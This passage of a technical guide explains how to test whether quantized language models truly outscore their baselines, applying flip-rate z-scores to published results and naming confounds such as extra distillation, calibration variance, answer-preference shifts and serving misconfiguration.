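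The two results are easier to reconcile for Devstral than for Qwen. A Devstral version with a KL of 0.26 scored 63.6, compared with about 69.6 near the baseline, so α is roughly 0.33. A straight line with this slope falls by only 0.6 points across the near-baseline group, and less than 0.2 points across the range that contains 12 of its 16 versions. The scores in that group have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a linear relationship could exist and still be useless for ranking these versions. The same calculation for Qwen gives a fall of about 1.2 points across its near-baseline group, which should have been easier to see. Instead, the version with the best score had the second-highest KL.

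Helcig and colleagues' own results contain a similar reversal. Of the two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.3-70B, the one with the lower KL (0.015 against 0.024) kept slightly less of the original's score (99.5% against 99.9%), although a gap that small may be noise. In a later paper on number formats, they found that accuracy agreed with the KL ranking wherever the differences exceeded noise, with one exception at 2 bits. That finding doesn't show how to rank versions whose differences are within noise. A KL of 0.3 is a good reason to expect damage, but the difference between 0.02 and 0.03 is too small to justify choosing one 4-bit download over another.

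## Judging a reported gain over the baseline

Few papers publish token probabilities or item-by-item answers, so a reader checking a claimed gain usually has only a table of scores. The reader can still use the number of items and a guess at the flip rate to test roughly whether the gain is larger than noise would explain. But the test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, and a quantized model can outscore its baseline for reasons unrelated to rounding.

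### A gain of 25 passages

Huang and colleagues quantize the weights, activations and key-value cache of LLaMA-2-7B to 4 bits. Their method learns scaling factors that spread out the outliers, and uses a new loss function to avoid adapting too closely to the 128 calibration texts (overfitting). To measure what the new loss function adds, they also test a simpler variant without it (an ablation).

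| Benchmark | Items | 16 bits | Simpler variant | Full method | Gain over simpler variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 73.92 | 71.57 | 72.06 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 69.06 | 67.42 | 67.90 | 0.48 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 46.16 | 42.63 | 43.07 | 0.44 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 74.54 | 72.69 | 73.09 | 0.40 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 79.05 | 77.21 | 77.57 | 0.36 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.98 | 73.03 | 73.36 | 0.33 |

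On LAMBADA, the full method gets 25 more passages right than the simpler variant and 96 fewer than the 16-bit model. Dividing each difference in accuracy by its standard error, √(flip rate/N), gives its z-score. Huang and colleagues don't report flip rates, so the table below gives z-scores for three assumed rates.

| Assumed flip rate | Standard error (points) | z for the 0.49-point gain | p for the gain | z for the 1.86-point loss from 16 bits |
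|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 7.7 |
| 5% | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.12 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 4.2 |

The gain is significant only if fewer than about 3.2% of the passages flip between the two variants. Dutta and colleagues measured a similar flip rate between an 8-bit model and its baseline, and 8.3% for a 4-bit Llama-2-7B chat model. The two variants here may resemble each other more than either resembles the baseline, but they also round activations to 4 bits, which adds flips. A rate of 5% to 10% seems more likely. At that rate, LAMBADA alone doesn't show that the new loss function helps.

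The loss relative to the 16-bit model would stop being significant only if the flip rate were above 46%, so it is almost certainly real. The full method and FlatQuant, a rival method, both score 72.06 on LAMBADA. The full method leads FlatQuant by an average of 0.37 points over the six benchmarks, but 85% of that lead comes from ARC-Easy.

### Six gains out of six

The full method beats the simpler variant on all six benchmarks. If each result were a coin toss, one or the other would win all six with probability 2/64, or about 0.03. Pooled across benchmarks, the full method has a net gain of about 86 correct answers out of 21,848 items, which is 3.3 standard errors at a flip rate of 3%, 2.6 at 5% and 1.8 at 10%. Together, the benchmarks are fairly good evidence that one of these two quantized models is better than the other.

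The six comparisons are much weaker evidence that the new loss function made the copy better, because they all use the same two checkpoints (saved copies of a model), and Huang and colleagues report no repetition with another calibration sample. If a copy's average score varied across calibration samples with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, the difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of 0.42 points, as large as the average gain. In another of their experiments, on LLaMA-3-8B, changing the calibration text or the number of training steps moved the scores by up to 0.3 points. A convincing test would make both variants from each of five or more calibration samples and compare them pair by pair.

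The full method's scores on PIQA, Winogrande, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge don't match a whole number of correct items, although all the 16-bit scores do. On PIQA's 1,838 items, for example, a single run can give 77.53% (1,425 right) or 77.58% (1,426 right), but not the reported 77.57%. An average over several runs, a different selection of items or a copying error would explain this, but Huang and colleagues mention none of these. The LAMBADA scores do match whole numbers, so this doesn't affect the calculation above.

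### Small gains on a Bangla test

*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) reports several quantized models that outscore their baselines. The table shows the paper's comparison of Qwen2.5-7B at 16 bits with an 8-bit GPTQ version on Bangla translations of five benchmarks. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's scores and item counts.

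| Benchmark | Items | 16 bits (%) | 8 bits (%) | Net gain (items) | Standard error at a 5% flip rate (items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 729 | 44.0 | 44.6 | +4 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,220 | 45.1 | 45.6 | +6 | 8 |
| OpenBookQA | 497 | 54.5 | 54.3 | −1 | 5 |
| PIQA | 1,840 | 61.7 | 61.8 | +2 | 10 |
| BoolQ | 729 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 0 | 6 |

The total net gain is 11 items out of 5,015, or 0.7 standard errors. Hossain and colleagues also saw scores change by up to 0.3% when they reran a test on the same hardware, which is more than the gain on PIQA. They sensibly treat the gains as noise.

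They also mention that GPTQ's adjustments might smooth out overfitting in the original weights and so act as a mild regularizer. Regularization is any technique that keeps a model from fitting accidental details of its training data, and adding noise during training is a standard form of it. Rounding the weights after training might conceivably have a similar effect. If so, the gain should recur with new calibration samples and on other benchmarks, and the model should also assign higher probabilities to unseen text. The Bangla results don't test this. The llama.cpp measurements for Llama 3 8B show the opposite, since perplexity rose with each reduction in precision.

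The largest change among the Qwen and Llama results is a loss by the 8-bit Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 33.3% on the Bangla MMLU against the baseline's 35.8%. The difference is about 18 items, or 3.0 standard errors at a flip rate of 5% and 2.1 at 10%. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless write that this model lost less than 1% on every benchmark. The loss may not come from rounding, because they list the baseline as an "Instruct" model (one trained to follow instructions), while the quantized copy's name lacks that word.

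### A shift in answer preference

A quantized model can also score above the baseline because rounding changes which answer it favors when it is guessing. Suppose a yes-or-no benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the model's answers to 200 of them are guesses. The right answer is "yes" for 120 of these and "no" for 80. If the model answers "yes" to half of each group, it gets 60 + 40 = 100 right. If rounding makes it answer "yes" to 80% of each group, it gets 96 + 16 = 112 right. Its benchmark score rises by 1.2 points, although it is no better at telling the two groups apart.

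Such a gain is not chance, since it would recur on new questions with the same share of "yes" answers. It would disappear on a balanced test and become a loss if most answers were "no". The flips reveal the shift: the model improves on questions whose answer is "yes" and gets worse on the others. (The scoring rule can have a similar effect, as when SmolLM2-1.7B gained almost 10 points under one rule and lost points under another.)

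A preference shift might explain why 4-bit OPT-175B gained 1.21 points on LAMBADA, or about 62 passages, in the 2022 GPTQ paper. That gain is 2.7 standard errors even at a flip rate of 10%. Luck is still possible because the paper makes many comparisons, but it is a less obvious explanation than it would be for a gain of 0.05 points. Ruling out stop words such as "the" raised GPT-2's LAMBADA score by more than 10 points. If rounding made OPT-175B slightly less likely to answer with such words, its score would rise even if it understood the passages no better. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be easy to count such answers from both models.

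### Extra training during compression

Some quantized models get additional training that their baseline doesn't. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Healing*, describe a clear example. They started from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and made the 4-bit version in two stages:

1. They cut the model to about 60 billion parameters and trained it at 16 bits to reproduce the 120B model's token probabilities. This kind of training is called distillation.
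2. They rounded the 60B model to 4 bits and distilled it from the 120B model again, for 400 steps of 64 texts each. At up to 32,000 tokens per text, that is as much as 0.8 billion tokens.

The 4-bit model matched or beat the 16-bit one on seven of nine benchmarks. It scored 7.4 points higher on a test of reasoning over long documents, 5.6 higher on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and 2.7 higher on a code-editing test, but 0.2 lower on MMLU-Pro and 1.4 lower on SciCode, a scientific programming test. However, only the 4-bit model had the second round of distillation. Ryskulov and colleagues attribute the gains to that round and state that their results don't show 4-bit numbers to be inherently better. To separate the effect of quantization from that of the extra distillation, they would have to give the 16-bit model the same 400 steps of distillation, which would probably improve it too.

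Some of the gains may also be noise. Ryskulov and colleagues ran each test once, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The 120B model scores 69.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, in one of their tables and 72.73 in another. This 3.7-point difference is larger than several of the reported gains.

*Quantization-Aware Healing*, a blog post by Tiene, García-Ferrero and colleagues, describes "a compressed, 4-bit model that outperforms its full-precision original". The "original" here is the 16-bit version of the 60B model, which is itself a compressed copy of a 120B model. The 120B model still leads by 1.6 points on GPQA Diamond, 4.2 on MMLU-Pro and 7.3 on the long-document test. OpenAI released most of the 120B model's weights in a 4-bit format.

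Much less training can also move a score. According to *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025), three to five minutes of tuning on 332 selected examples brought the mathematics scores of 4-bit models back toward their baselines. In *Fixing Quantization with Lightweight Adapters*, Mohammadi (2026) adds small trainable components to quantized models, and some of the resulting models beat the 32-bit original. In both cases, a fair test of rounding would need a baseline trained on the same examples.

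Even methods not described as retraining can fit a model to particular texts. When Huang and colleagues ran more calibration steps on LLaMA-3-8B with an ordinary loss function, its perplexity on the calibration text fell from 5.67 to 4.80. The 16-bit model has a perplexity of 6.14 on the same corpus's test set, so the quantized model could seem better. But its ARC-Challenge score fell from 48.35 to 48.07, while the 16-bit model scored 53.50. A gain on calibration text is therefore not evidence of a better model.

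### Serving settings and software faults

A difference can be far too large for chance and still have little to do with the number of bits. Willison (2024), in *Quantization matters*, reports a test by Paul Gauthier, the developer of the coding assistant Aider. Gauthier ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on Aider's code-editing benchmark in several versions:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original 16-bit weights | 71.4% |
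| 16 bits, run with Ollama | 71.4% |
| 4 bits (q4_K_M), run with Ollama | 53.4% |

The benchmark had 133 exercises at the time, so the scores correspond to 95 and 71 solved. At most 100 exercises could have flipped between the two results (38 gains and 62 losses), and even then the difference of 24 exercises would be 2.4 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The default context window in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, could produce a gap like this. It is 2,048 tokens, according to Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026), so the model receives no more text than that unless the user raises the limit. In late 2024, a forum user called lynx found that Aider was sending Ollama only 2,048 tokens of a conversation that Aider counted as 16,836. A model that isn't given most of the code will fail to edit it correctly at any precision.

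However, the 16-bit version also ran on Ollama and lost nothing. If both versions had the same context window, that setting can't explain the gap by itself. Willison doesn't give the settings, so the cause is unknown. Rerunning both versions with the same, sufficiently large window would show whether 4-bit rounding causes the gap. Until then, the 18 points are a difference between two configurations that may differ in more than rounding.

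Time limits can favor the quantized model instead. The Los Techies post describes a 17-gigabyte model on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Part of the model spilled into slower memory, and the model couldn't produce a useful answer within 300 seconds. A smaller quantized version that fits on the card could finish in time and score higher without being better at the task.

The Bangla study contains an even more suspicious loss. An 8-bit version of GPT-OSS-20B scored 18.8% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, down from 44.0% for the baseline. Its scores on all five benchmarks were within about one standard error of chance. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the file format, the calibration data or the model's design may have caused the loss. But OpenAI released most of this model's weights in 4 bits, so it is hard to see how storing them in 8 bits could destroy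 its performance. The quantized copy also has "ShiningValiant3" in its name, which suggests that it comes from a version with further training. A faulty conversion or a mismatch between model and software seems more likely than damage from rounding.

This model's baseline scored just 53.9% on BoolQ, where guessing gives about 50%, so it could lose only about 4 points before reaching chance. Its 3-point loss therefore doesn't support Hossain and colleagues' further conclusion that reading comprehension survives quantization.

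The 39-point drop of the 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B, which Kübler and colleagues suspect came from a software bug, had similar warning signs. With about 9,400 losses and 1,400 gains, McNemar's test clearly shows that the answers got worse. But 53% of the items flipped, compared with 11% to 13% in the two smaller models with 4-bit weights. The loss was also more than 20 times that of the 8B model, although larger models usually lose less.

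A fault in the baseline's test can create a false gain in the same way. Kübler and colleagues left out the MATH benchmark for the 70B model, where the baseline scored close to zero because its answers were misread. A quantized version that formatted its answers differently would have appeared to beat it by a huge margin.

### What to do with only a table

1. **Identify the two models.** Check that they had the same weights before rounding, that neither had extra training, and that the same people tested both with the same software, prompt and scoring rule. If the baseline score comes from another paper, the difference may have no meaning.
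2. **Compare the claim with the numbers.** Huang and colleagues' abstract promises an accuracy drop of less than 1% for LLaMA-3-8B at 4 bits, but their table shows the average falling from 73.23 to 71.46.
3. **Convert points into items.** In the exact test, a net difference of fewer than six items is never significant at the 5% level. If a score doesn't correspond to a whole number of items, look for an average over several runs or an unusual test set.
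4. **Calculate z for several flip rates.** Use 3%, 5% and 10% for answers scored by token probabilities, and 20% as well for long written answers. For two accuracies A and B, written as fractions, the flip rate can't exceed A + B or 2 − A − B, whichever is smaller.
5. **Count the comparisons.** Include every benchmark, model and setting that could have produced the highlighted gain, and apply a stricter threshold accordingly.
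6. **Look at the neighboring results.** The 4-bit LLaMA-3-70B gained 0.05 points on LAMBADA but lost between 0.43 and 1.42 points on the other five benchmarks in the same row. A gain that appears only once deserves little weight, and a drop many times larger than in similar models suggests a fault.

### What to do with item-by-item results

1. **Match the items.** Confirm that both models received identical prompts, and count empty, cut-off and unreadable answers separately for each model.
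2. **Count losses and gains.** Run the exact test and calculate the interval for the difference. If the claim is that the models are equally good, compare the interval with a margin declared in advance. Kübler and colleagues provide a script that does the testing for results from the LM Evaluation Harness.
3. **Sort the flips.** Group them by right answer, position of the right option and subject to look for a shift in preference, and rescore the answers under a second rule if the raw data allow it.
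4. **Repeat the test.** Run the baseline again, with the items in a different order. If the difference is surprisingly large, try both models in another program.
5. **Use new items.** If you noticed the gain only after looking at many results, test it on questions that played no part in finding it.
6. **Repeat the quantization.** A claim about a method needs several copies made with different calibration samples, and a baseline with the same extra training.

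The wording of a conclusion should match the evidence:

| Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| Table only, z below 1.96 at every plausible flip rate | "The published scores don't establish a difference." |
| Table only, z above 1.96 at some plausible flip rates | "There may be a difference, depending on the unreported flip rate." |
| Table only, z above 1.96 at every plausible flip rate | "These two models probably differ on this benchmark, for whatever reason." |
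| Item results, significant gain, one quantized copy | "This copy scored higher than its baseline on this benchmark." |
| Item results, whole interval within the declared margin | "The two models are equivalent within that margin on this benchmark." |
| Item results, neither significant nor within the margin | "The test is inconclusive." |
| Significant gain, but only the quantized model had extra training | "Quantization and further training together raised the score." |
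| Gain repeated over several calibration samples, with equal training and settings | "This quantization method improves this model on this benchmark." |
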